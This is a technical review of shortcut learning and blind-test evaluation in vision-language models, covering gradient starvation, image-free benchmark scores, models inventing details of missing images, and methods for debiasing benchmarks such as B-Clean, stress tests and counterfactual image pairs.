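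They proved the bias for networks with one hidden layer on a toy dataset, measured it in several architectures on their artificial datasets, and only conjectured that it holds more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic data because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

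Applying this to vision-language models also requires assuming that the text route is simpler. This is probably true for "What color is the plate?", because the text route only requires linking a few words to "white", whereas the visual route requires finding the plate among 576 image vectors and identifying its color. But simplicity depends on what the network has already learned, and identifying color might be easy for a model with a good vision encoder.

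### Gradient starvation

A shortcut can also slow the learning of other rules by making the loss small. In the toy plate example, the gradient on the logit is the predicted probability of "white" minus 1 for a white plate, or minus 0 for a blue one. Once the model has learned that 90% of plates are white, the gradient is −0.1 on each white plate and +0.9 on each blue plate. These cancel out on average, so b stops changing. The average size, ignoring the sign, is

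$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

This is also the size of the gradient on w when x is ±1. With balanced data it would be 0.5.

| | 50% white | 90% white | 99% white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without the image | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Most the image can lower the loss | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Mean absolute gradient on the logit | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Half of the 0.18 comes from the blue plates, though they make up only a tenth of the examples. At 90% white, the learned prior cuts the training signal for the visual route to a bit over a third of its value with balanced data, which would slow learning but not stop it. At 99% white, the signal is 1/25 of that balanced value, and a short training run might end before the visual route has developed.

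*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this kind of effect. It considered data in which one feature appears in every example and a second appears in only some. As the network learns the common feature, the gradient for the rarer one shrinks.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the data, and let z₂* be how strongly the fully trained network responds to another feature. The first feature starves the second if

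$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that when two features of unequal strength are coupled in training under cross-entropy loss, making one stronger makes the trained network respond less to the other. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. Neither assumption fits a vision-language model, though the paper's experiments extend to ordinary image classifiers.

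The clearest of these for the plate question used photos of celebrities. The network had to classify hair as blond or dark, but blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photos. Ordinary training reached 94.61% accuracy on average and 40.35% on the worst-performing group. The researchers then added a penalty that kept the network's outputs from becoming too extreme, which leaves more gradient for other features. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.24%, while the average fell to 91.64%. The photos were the same, so they contained information about hair color that ordinary training had failed to exploit. (The penalty had four settings that needed tuning, which makes the method harder to use than it sounds.)

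*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) offers related evidence from a network that combines the outputs of three encoders, one for each type of input, only near the end. In the most uneven version of its dataset, the encoder with the most training data reached only 2.6% accuracy within the joint network, while a separate network trained on the same input reached 74.4%. The paper suggests that the joint network's training loss reached zero before any encoder had learned useful features. This fits the idea that a low loss can end learning too early, but it doesn't show one input dominating the others, because all three encoders did badly.

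These studies do not show that the same thing happens between the text and the image in a vision-language model. A direct test would track the gradient reaching the connector as the model learns the answer frequencies, and compare it across datasets with different amounts of skew.

### Long responses

In a long response, the image may matter for only a few words. The chain rule for mutual information shows how its value is spread over the tokens:

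$$I(A; V \mid I) = \sum_{i} I(A_i; V \mid I, A_{<i})$$

Each term is the information that the image adds about one token, given the instruction and the correct earlier tokens. In "The plate is white", the question makes "The plate is" easy to predict, so nearly all the information the image adds is about "white". If the next sentence mentions "this white plate", the image adds almost nothing about the second "white", because teacher forcing has already given the model the first one.

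Tokens that the model already predicts well have small gradients, so the easy words in a response don't necessarily outweigh the important one. If the loss adds up the tokens, the gradient from "white" is the same size whether there are three easy words around it or thirty. It shrinks only if the loss is divided by the length of the response. In that case, "white" gets half the weight in a two-token answer ("white" and the stop token) but a fifth in "The plate is white".

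The equation is exact, but only measurement can show how unevenly the visual information is spread in real training data. Zhou and colleagues compute the visual contribution for whole responses, so their results don't show how it is spread within each response. Long descriptions also mention many separate facts about an image, so they may well contain more visual information in total than a short answer.

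### The best possible model uses the image

The strongest objection to the causal argument is that ignoring an informative image doesn't minimize the response-only loss. The loss of a model with access to the image splits in the same way as the text-only predictor's. It reaches its minimum, H(A|V,I), only when the model's probabilities match p(A|V,I), the true frequencies of responses given the image and the instruction. A model that ignores the image can match them only if the image adds no information about the response beyond what the instruction gives.

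In the skewed plate example, a model that relies on the text can't get below 0.47 bits, while a model that uses the image can reach zero. The second model can therefore reach a lower loss whether or not the instruction is masked. If training produces the first model, something must have kept training from reaching the minimum loss. Plausible causes include skewed data, too little training, a weak visual pathway and a strong prior from pretraining. Cai and colleagues review several such explanations, including connectors that are too simple and tuning that overwrites useful visual features. *V-GIFT* hypothesizes that the cause is training examples that the model can solve from language alone.

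This objection seems to refute the claim that the mask alone causes shortcuts. It is less effective against the weaker claim that response-only training on typical data tends to end in shortcuts, because real training stops long before the theoretical minimum. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* even calls asymptotic analysis irrelevant to how deep networks combine inputs, because early training determines the outcome. The celebrity experiment is a milder example of the gap between trained and ideal models. Hair color is usually visible in a photo, so an ideal classifier would have done well on blond men too.

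An ideal model can also fail when the data change. In an experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, a network sorts handwritten digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. During training, color matches the label 85% of the time on average, while shape matches it 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. In the test, color matches the label 10% of the time. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for one trained on gray images.

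Even a model that combined color and shape perfectly would follow the color whenever the two disagreed, because the training data favor color by odds of almost 2 to 1, and so it would score 10% on the test. More training would not fix this, because the misleading rule is the best one for the training data. A vision-language model has a similar problem when its images are unclear and the answer frequencies later change.

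The mask may still contribute. If the loss also covered the instruction, the total value of the image would be

$$I(I, A; V) = I(I; V) + I(A; V \mid I)$$

The response-only loss leaves out the first term on the right, which scores the question. Detecting a plate in the image helps the model predict the question "What color is the plate?", so scoring the question can also train the model to use the image. Zhou and colleagues report that their version of question scoring raised the visual contribution by 9%. The second term, which scores the answer, is the same with or without the mask, so the mask removes some potential visual training but doesn't increase the reward for guessing the answer.

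### Planting a shortcut

Natural datasets make it hard to separate these causes, because nobody knows exactly which shortcuts they contain. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) therefore added shortcuts of their own. They gave each image a number unrelated to what it showed, placed that number at the top of the image as handwritten digits, and added the same number to the end of the image's captions.

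They used these data to train two models, a pretrained CLIP and a VSE++ trained from scratch, with a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption among the others in a batch. When every image had a unique number, both models matched test images and captions perfectly as long as the numbers were present. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero. CLIP did worse than it had before this training, so it had lost some of its ability to use features it already had.

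Bleeker and colleagues also tested whether the mere presence of the numbers hurt performance. When only the images or only the captions had numbers, the shortcut couldn't help with matching. CLIP's performance didn't fall, and VSE++'s fell only slightly when the numbers were in the captions. They then varied how many different numbers they used. When every pair had the same number, nothing changed. As the number of distinct numbers increased, the models depended on them more and did worse without them.

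This is good evidence that an easy cue can displace useful features, even in a pretrained model. It also shows that shortcuts don't require a masked instruction, because contrastive training uses the whole caption without a mask. The comparison with LLaVA-1.5 has limits, though. A unique number solves the matching task completely, so training doesn't require the model to learn anything else, but in the skewed plate question the shortcut fails one time in ten. Contrastive training also produces representations for matching, whereas a vision-language model generates text.

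A closer test would be to plant a cue in a vision-language model's training instructions and vary how often the cue predicts the answer. Training one copy with a loss on only the response and another with a loss on the instruction too would show how much leaving the instruction out of the loss affects the model's reliance on the cue. Repeating this with balanced data, where the cue doesn't predict the answer, would show how much of that reliance comes from the correlation in the data.

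*V-GIFT* comes closer to testing the data explanation in a vision-language model. It kept the response-only loss and added tasks such as picture rotation, equal to 3% to 10% of the original dataset. Scores on benchmarks that require careful use of the image rose in almost all the settings tested, including control experiments with the same number of training steps. So a better mix of data can improve visual performance even with the mask in place. This doesn't prove that the original weakness came from shortcuts, because the new tasks might have taught visual skills that the model lacked.

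### What tuning changes inside the model

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, found many signs of visual learning inside tuned models, where there should be few if the text route prevented the visual one from developing. They gave several models the same question twice, once with an image and once with a caption describing it. After instruction tuning, the two forms produced closely related internal representations in the middle layers of the language model. Tuning had apparently connected visual features to concepts the language model already had from text.

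They also tested whether these layers mattered. In three models, letting the image features skip the first six layers preserved more than 90% of the performance that depended on the image, while skipping about half of the network removed nearly all of it. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 on its usual data gave 98.9% of the performance of full tuning. Training only the other layers still gave 93.7%, so the middle layers seem to be the best place for visual learning, though not the only one.

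These results count against an extreme version of gradient starvation, because the models went through ordinary visual instruction tuning and still developed a working visual route. But a model with such a route can still answer "white" from the text, especially when the question strongly suggests it. Palacios and colleagues didn't test for this. In their layer-skipping experiments, they set the score of a model with no image features to zero, so the results leave out whatever the model can answer from the text alone.

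## Testing a model without the image

A blind test measures what a model can answer from the text alone, which Palacios and colleagues left out. The model gets the usual questions without usable images, and the difference between its normal score and its blind score is the vision-blind gap. Zhou and colleagues' visual contribution is the same comparison made with probabilities. The test is simple to run and works on any model, but its results are easy to misread.

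### Ways of taking the image away

The simplest blind test leaves the image out and changes nothing else, so the prompt may still refer to "the image". Some researchers instead tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Others give the model a useless image. Zhou and colleagues used random noise, while Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, used blank images and images shuffled between questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used blank images and wrong images, both from the same domain as the question and from a different one.

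These versions can give quite different scores. If the photo of the plate is blank, a model can default to "white". If it is swapped for a photo of a blue plate, a model that uses the image will answer "blue" and get the question wrong. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), which stress-tested models on medical benchmarks, reports that accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers swapped the images. The drop shows that the images affected the answers, but not what the models would have scored with no image, which could well have been higher than 52%.

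Refusals can also make a model's score without the image misleading. A model that declines to answer because it has no image is behaving well, but the scoring may count the refusal as a wrong answer, as Brown and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4o. If a model could answer half the questions correctly from the text but declines 40% of the time, it scores about 30%, which makes the text look less informative than it is.

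### Frontier models without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). It left out the images but kept the prompts, most of which told the model to answer from the image or video and to pick exactly one option.

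On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The models also described images that didn't exist. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. For a separate test, they wrote 200 open-ended questions about missing images. All the models they tried gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

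GPT-5 judged the responses in that test, counting a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* checked two automated judges of its own against human labels and found that both overestimated the mirage rate. The 60% figure might therefore be somewhat high, though the examples leave little doubt that the behavior is common.

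Without the image, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and the reason for it. The comparison prompt gave no hint that anything was missing. In MMMU-Pro, the model did worse with the added text in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model operates in two ways: it relies cautiously on obvious clues when told to guess, and also exploits hidden patterns in the dataset when it proceeds as if the image were there. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, and this probably misses some of them. The explanation for the model's behavior is less certain, because the experiment covers one model and one wording. The researchers told the model that the image was missing, but they also asked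 it to guess and to give a written reason, and any of these might have lowered the score.

There is better evidence that the models had learned something about these particular datasets. Without the images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They removed the images to find out how well a model could do with text alone. On the held-out test, the model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it's unlikely to have memorized the test in pretraining.

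The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions with the same regularities as the test, while the radiologists presumably had no such practice. Unlike the people in *Ask Your Neurons*, the radiologists had the images, and they still scored lower than the model. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret an X-ray.

### Correcting for chance

The 70–80% figure divides the blind score by the normal score, and both include lucky guesses. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then

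$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}$$

With four options, the chance score c is 25%. A blind score of 56% then gives a corrected score k of 41%, and a normal score of 80% gives k = 73%. The model keeps 70% of its performance without the image if we divide the raw scores, but only 56% if we divide the corrected ones. The distortion from using raw scores is larger for yes/no questions, which make up the VQA-RAD test. Random guessing scores 50% on these, which is 62.5% of a normal score of 80%, although its corrected share is zero.

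Asadi and colleagues give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly blind on three benchmarks, so the correction is possible for those. The last two columns are calculated from their numbers:

| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Blind | With image | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
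| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Even before the correction, these shares average 63%, which is below the headline figure. The headline also includes Claude Opus 4.5, VQA-RAD and the video benchmarks, which may account for the difference. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than the images added. Gemini-3-Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. (The counts might come from a separate run.)

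After the correction, an average of 47% of the above-chance performance remains without any image, which is still a serious problem for a visual benchmark. But Gemini-3-Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so higher scores don't have to come from better guessing.

The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or picks at random, but a real model may rule out two options and guess between the others. It also assumes that correct answers are evenly spread across the options, so it gives credit to a model that always answers "yes" when "yes" is the more common answer.

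### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model under comparison takes the benchmark blind, and the filter removes every question that at least one of them answered correctly. The models then take the remaining questions with images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models as candidates, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark:

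| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before → after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before → after | Gemini-3-Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Much of the removal could be due to luck. If three models guess independently among five options, each misses a given question with probability 0.8, and all three miss it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. B-Clean would then remove about 49% of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. The share removed grows as a researcher compares more models, reaching 89% with ten such guessers.

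Models that find the same clues should tend to answer the same questions correctly without the image. The three models showed hardly any such tendency on MicroVQA. Given their blind scores, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions if their successes had been unrelated, and it removed 77%. The same calculation gives 82% for MedXpertQA-MM and 85% for MMMU-Pro, but B-Clean removed 74% and 75%, so shared clues probably played a larger part there.

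GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because B-Clean keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If the wording leads the model to the same wrong option when the image is present, it gets the question wrong again. A model that ignored images and always repeated the answer it gave without them would score zero. The filter also keeps faulty questions that nobody can answer. So the fall from 61.5% to 15.4% doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.1's original score was illusory.

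Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute and recommend using them only to rank the models evaluated. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place, but the new order depends on about five questions in MMMU-Pro and ten in MedXpertQA-MM, which is too few to conclude much.

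On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 72.8% of the questions that all three models had failed without the image. Text shortcuts can hardly explain that result.

Repeating the blind test several times and removing only the questions a model usually gets right would reduce the effect of luck. Comparing the filtered benchmark with a random subset of the same size would also help, and Brown and colleagues do this in their work on pruning.

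### What a model could learn to answer blind

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can answer already. Brown and colleagues wanted to measure what a model could learn from a benchmark's own regularities, such as the frequency of "2" among VSI-Bench's counting answers. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Remove the images and split the questions, with their answer options, into five random parts.
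2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the parts and their correct answers.
3. Test it on the fifth part. Each question gets a bias score, which is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct number.
4. Repeat until every part has been the held-out one, so that each question has a score from a model that never trained on it.
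5. Average the bias scores, and subtract what the same model scored before it was tuned.

Subtracting the first score separates statistical shortcuts from knowledge-based ones. That score already includes the questions Qwen2-7B can answer from pretraining, so the gain comes from patterns in the test set or from learning the expected form of the answer. The procedure takes 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, so it is practical to run before releasing a benchmark.

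| Benchmark | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. They are large on the two benchmarks whose questions come from templates. On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing from the other questions, yet GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Success on MMMU without the image therefore seems to come mainly from knowledge, and rebalancing the answers wouldn't remove it.

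The stress test also detects problems that an ordinary blind test misses. The untuned model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), which its designers had filtered to require vision. Tuning raised the first score by 13.6 points but the second by only 5.4.

The exact gains depend on the method. On MMMU, Brown and colleagues found a small loss when they averaged probabilities but a gain of 5.4 points when they counted correct answers. On CV-Bench, the gain varied between about 13 and 18 points from run to run. The VSI-Bench result is steadier. Several VSI-Bench questions can concern the same room, so a random split might let the model learn about a room from one question and use that knowledge on another. Keeping each room's questions on the same side of the split reduced the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

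A small gain also doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. A stronger text model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and no text-only model can find a shortcut in the image.

### Tuning on 10,000 similar questions

The stress test tunes a model on the test set, which is legitimate only for the benchmark's designer. Training on similar questions is ordinary practice, so Brown and colleagues generated VSI-Train-10k, a set of 10,000 questions that uses VSI-Bench's templates but separate scenes. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model that takes in video, on these questions.

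Tuning raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video, a gain of 20.4 points. Without the video, the score rose 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7, which is higher than the original model scored with the video.

This is the most direct evidence so far that tuning can teach a vision-language model statistical shortcuts. Pretraining alone can't explain the 18.8-point gain, because the same model scored that much lower before tuning. Learning the format and the most common answers can't fully explain it either, since always giving the most frequent answer for each question type scores only 34.0. Someone who saw only the scores with video would probably have credited the whole 20.4-point gain to better spatial reasoning.

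Shortcuts did not necessarily produce 18.8 of those 20.4 points, because a model may have two ways to reach the same answer. For example, tuning may have taught it both the usual size of a dishwasher and how to judge size from the video. The blind test shows that knowing the usual size is enough, but not which method the model uses when it has the video. Still, the gap between its scores with and without the video grew by only 1.6 points, so the benchmark gives very little evidence of visual learning.

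Brown and colleagues removed the most guessable questions from VSI-Bench. Their general method, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, because removing some questions changes which others are predictable. For the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, they instead wrote filters by hand for each type of question. These filters removed 54% of the benchmark, including questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category.

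| LLaVA-Video-7B | VSI-Bench, with video | VSI-Bench, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +17.4 | +11.7 |

On the debiased questions, tuning widened the gap by 5.7 points. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the videos, but the easy questions had hidden this. It had also learned shortcuts that still worked on the remaining questions.

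The comparison with random removal makes this more convincing than B-Clean's results. For the tuned model, the filters widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7, while removing 54% of the questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The automated method removed the same share of questions and widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, where there was little to learn, pruning had no more effect than random removal.

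However, pruning also changed the mix of skills the benchmark tests. The hand-written filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. When Brown and colleagues used a much simpler statistical model as the diagnostic instead of Qwen2-7B, it selected almost entirely different questions for removal. For five other vision-language models, the gap changed by only −0.5 to +2.2 points on the debiased version, so the large effect is limited to models that had already scored well without the image.

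The experiment shows that questions made from the same templates as the test are enough to produce the problem. It didn't vary the training loss, so it can't establish whether leaving the instruction out of the loss contributed.

### Which inputs are enough for an answer

Multiple-choice questions have another part that can be tested alone, the answer options. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, pooled 7,706 questions from six medical datasets and gave models four versions of each. These are the averages for 13 configurations of open models, with the last column calculated from a chance level of 22.1%:

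| What the model receives | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 100% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 79% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 54% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 19% |

The models got almost 30% right with neither the image nor the question. A text model trained to guess from the options did much better on some datasets, reaching 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%. (It also received the name of the dataset and facts about the options, such as their lengths.)

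One clue is that the correct option is sometimes the longest, perhaps because question writers take more care to make it precise. To test whether models use this clue, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options in 306 such questions, leaving the image, the question and the correct option unchanged. Across 17 model configurations, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, and models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

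Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer wrong option might attract a model because the added detail makes it more plausible. They therefore also shortened only the correct option. In a test with the options alone, models then chose it 6.8 points less often. Together, the two results make it quite likely that models prefer longer options because of their length.

Wang and colleagues also built MedQA-MM, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, by filtering and repairing items from three of the datasets. Without the image, accuracy is 5.2% with the question and options and 12.3% with the options alone. Both are well below chance, which is at least 20%, so the selection has the same side effect as B-Clean's. With the image, question and options, average accuracy is 26.6%, slightly lower than the 28.5% with only the image and options.

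Flaws in the benchmark explain part of this low score, so it isn't purely a measure of how well the models interpret medical images without shortcuts. A filter that keeps the questions models fail will also keep flawed questions. When medical experts classified 70 errors on this benchmark, they attributed 29 to problems with the questions or data, 21 to reasoning, 15 to visual understanding and the rest to shortcuts or scoring.

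### What blind success leaves open

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a test asks for the color of the plate in each photo, and 90% of the plates are white. A model that reads every color correctly from the photos scores 100%. If it answers "white" whenever the photo is removed, it still scores 90%, even though it used the photo for every answer in the normal test.

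Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of overlap is common. Adding the image raised accuracy by 8.7 points when the models already had the question and options, which is the vision-blind gap, but by 14.1 points when they had only the options. The models could evidently get more from the images than the gap suggests, but they could already get some of the same answers from the question.

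A wide gap between accuracy with and without the image doesn't prove good visual reasoning either. Many of the medical images have arrows or circles that mark the important finding, and any help from these marks widens the gap. When Wang and colleagues had the marks edited out of 200 images, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for one Qwen3.5 model but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-5.4.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also answer from the text when the image is present. They labeled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in nearly the same words, with and without the image. If the model responded that it couldn't answer without the image, they labeled its response with the image as grounded. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the model's internal activations while it had the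 image. On radiology questions, probes trained on pairs of reworded questions were right 72–75% of the time for the two models tested, compared with 50% for guessing.

So there is some internal difference between the two groups of responses, but the labels don't establish that the difference is in how the model uses the image. The model that reads every plate correctly would say "The plate is white" with or without the photo, and would get the mirage label. Another probe, which received the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 96–97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also come from comparing the responses with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their labels heuristic and their findings correlational.

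*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* points out that its experiment has no condition with a wrong image. A photo of a blue plate would show whether the answer "white" came from the image or from the text.

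## Telling learned reasoning from pattern matching

Swapping in a photo of a blue plate tests whether a model's answer follows the color. A model that passes might still fail if the plate is square or the question has a misleading phrase in it. Saying that a model "has learned the reasoning" amounts to at least four claims, and each needs its own test:

1. Invariance: the answer stays the same when irrelevant wording or layout changes, such as where the plate stands on the table.
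2. Sensitivity: the answer changes to the right one when a relevant fact changes, such as the plate's color.
3. Transfer: the skill works on combinations that training didn't include, such as a color and a shape of plate that never occurred together.
4. Faithfulness: the intermediate steps that the model writes affect its answer, so a different step can lead to a different answer.

A model can satisfy one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, a model that answers "white" to everything is perfectly invariant, even though it ignores the image. Even if a model names every color correctly, the explanation it writes may have no influence on its answer.

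### Changing what shouldn't matter

Geometry suits tests of invariance because a program can redraw a diagram without changing the problem. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built MathLens, a benchmark of 926 geometry problems with eight versions of each diagram. They started from a formal list of the facts in each problem, such as which segments are equal, and used software to draw diagrams that fit the list. They made the variants by rotating or flipping the diagram, relabeling its points or adding extra elements, none of which changed the correct answer. They then measured how often a model's answers agreed across versions.

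Reinforcement learning made the models more consistent, while supervised tuning on image-and-text examples made them less so. Chung and colleagues suspect overfitting. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

High agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence of reasoning unless the answers are also accurate, because a model that gives the same wrong answer for every diagram has 100% agreement.

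A question's wording can also mislead a model, even when the image stays the same. In *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with both questions in a pair about the same image. One asked directly about something visible, and the other contained a false assumption, a hypothetical change or an irrelevant description. If a model got the direct question right and the leading one wrong, they counted it as misled despite understanding the image.

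GPT-4o was misled in 19.5% of the cases where it had answered the direct question correctly. For VILA1.5-13B, the weakest of the 15 models, the figure was 62.3%. These models are from 2024. One correct answer out of four options is also weak evidence of understanding, since a model can guess it. Based on the published rates, GPT-4o answered about 81% of the direct questions correctly. If some of those answers were guesses, luck could account for about 6 of the 19.5 points, which leaves most of the effect unexplained. However, the leading question was often a different question and may have been harder.

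A cleaner test keeps the question and adds one misleading sentence. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, using math problems whose entire text was in the image, so the model needed no facts from the prompt. They added hints such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B", where B was wrong. They included only problems the model usually solved without the hint, and sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without.

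Across the four Qwen models tested, every kind of hint made the suggested answer more likely, except a debugging message that mentioned the answer indirectly. The models could solve these problems from the image, so the hints were overriding answers they were able to find.

### Changing the one fact that matters

A counterfactual pair is two test items that differ only in the fact that should change the answer. Goyal and colleagues' second images were an early approximation of such pairs. Pairs are most useful when a model gets credit only if it answers both items correctly.

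*NaturalBench* (2024) combines two photos with two questions, so that the right answer changes with the photo and with the question. It starts from similar photos that older models, such as CLIP, matched with each other's captions. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, and two people checked each item. A text-only GPT-3.5 tuned on half of the benchmark did no better than chance on the other half.

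The top three rows here are arithmetic for imaginary models, and the rest are results from *NaturalBench*, except for the last column, which is calculated from them:

| | Single items correct | Both images correct | All four correct | Same answer to both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the question alone | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 6% | 50% |
| Right 80% of the time, independently | 80% | 64% | 41% | 32% |
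| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 12.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 31% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| Humans | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |

Pair scoring can distinguish a model that ignores the images from one that guesses, but single-item accuracy can't. The last column relies on each question having two possible answers, one correct for each image. A model that gets exactly one of the two images right must therefore have given the same answer for both. The share of questions where this happens is twice the difference between single-item accuracy and both-images accuracy.

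LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer for both images on 59% of the questions. When it gave different answers, each matched the correct image 92% of the time. So its main problem was failing to respond to the difference between the images.

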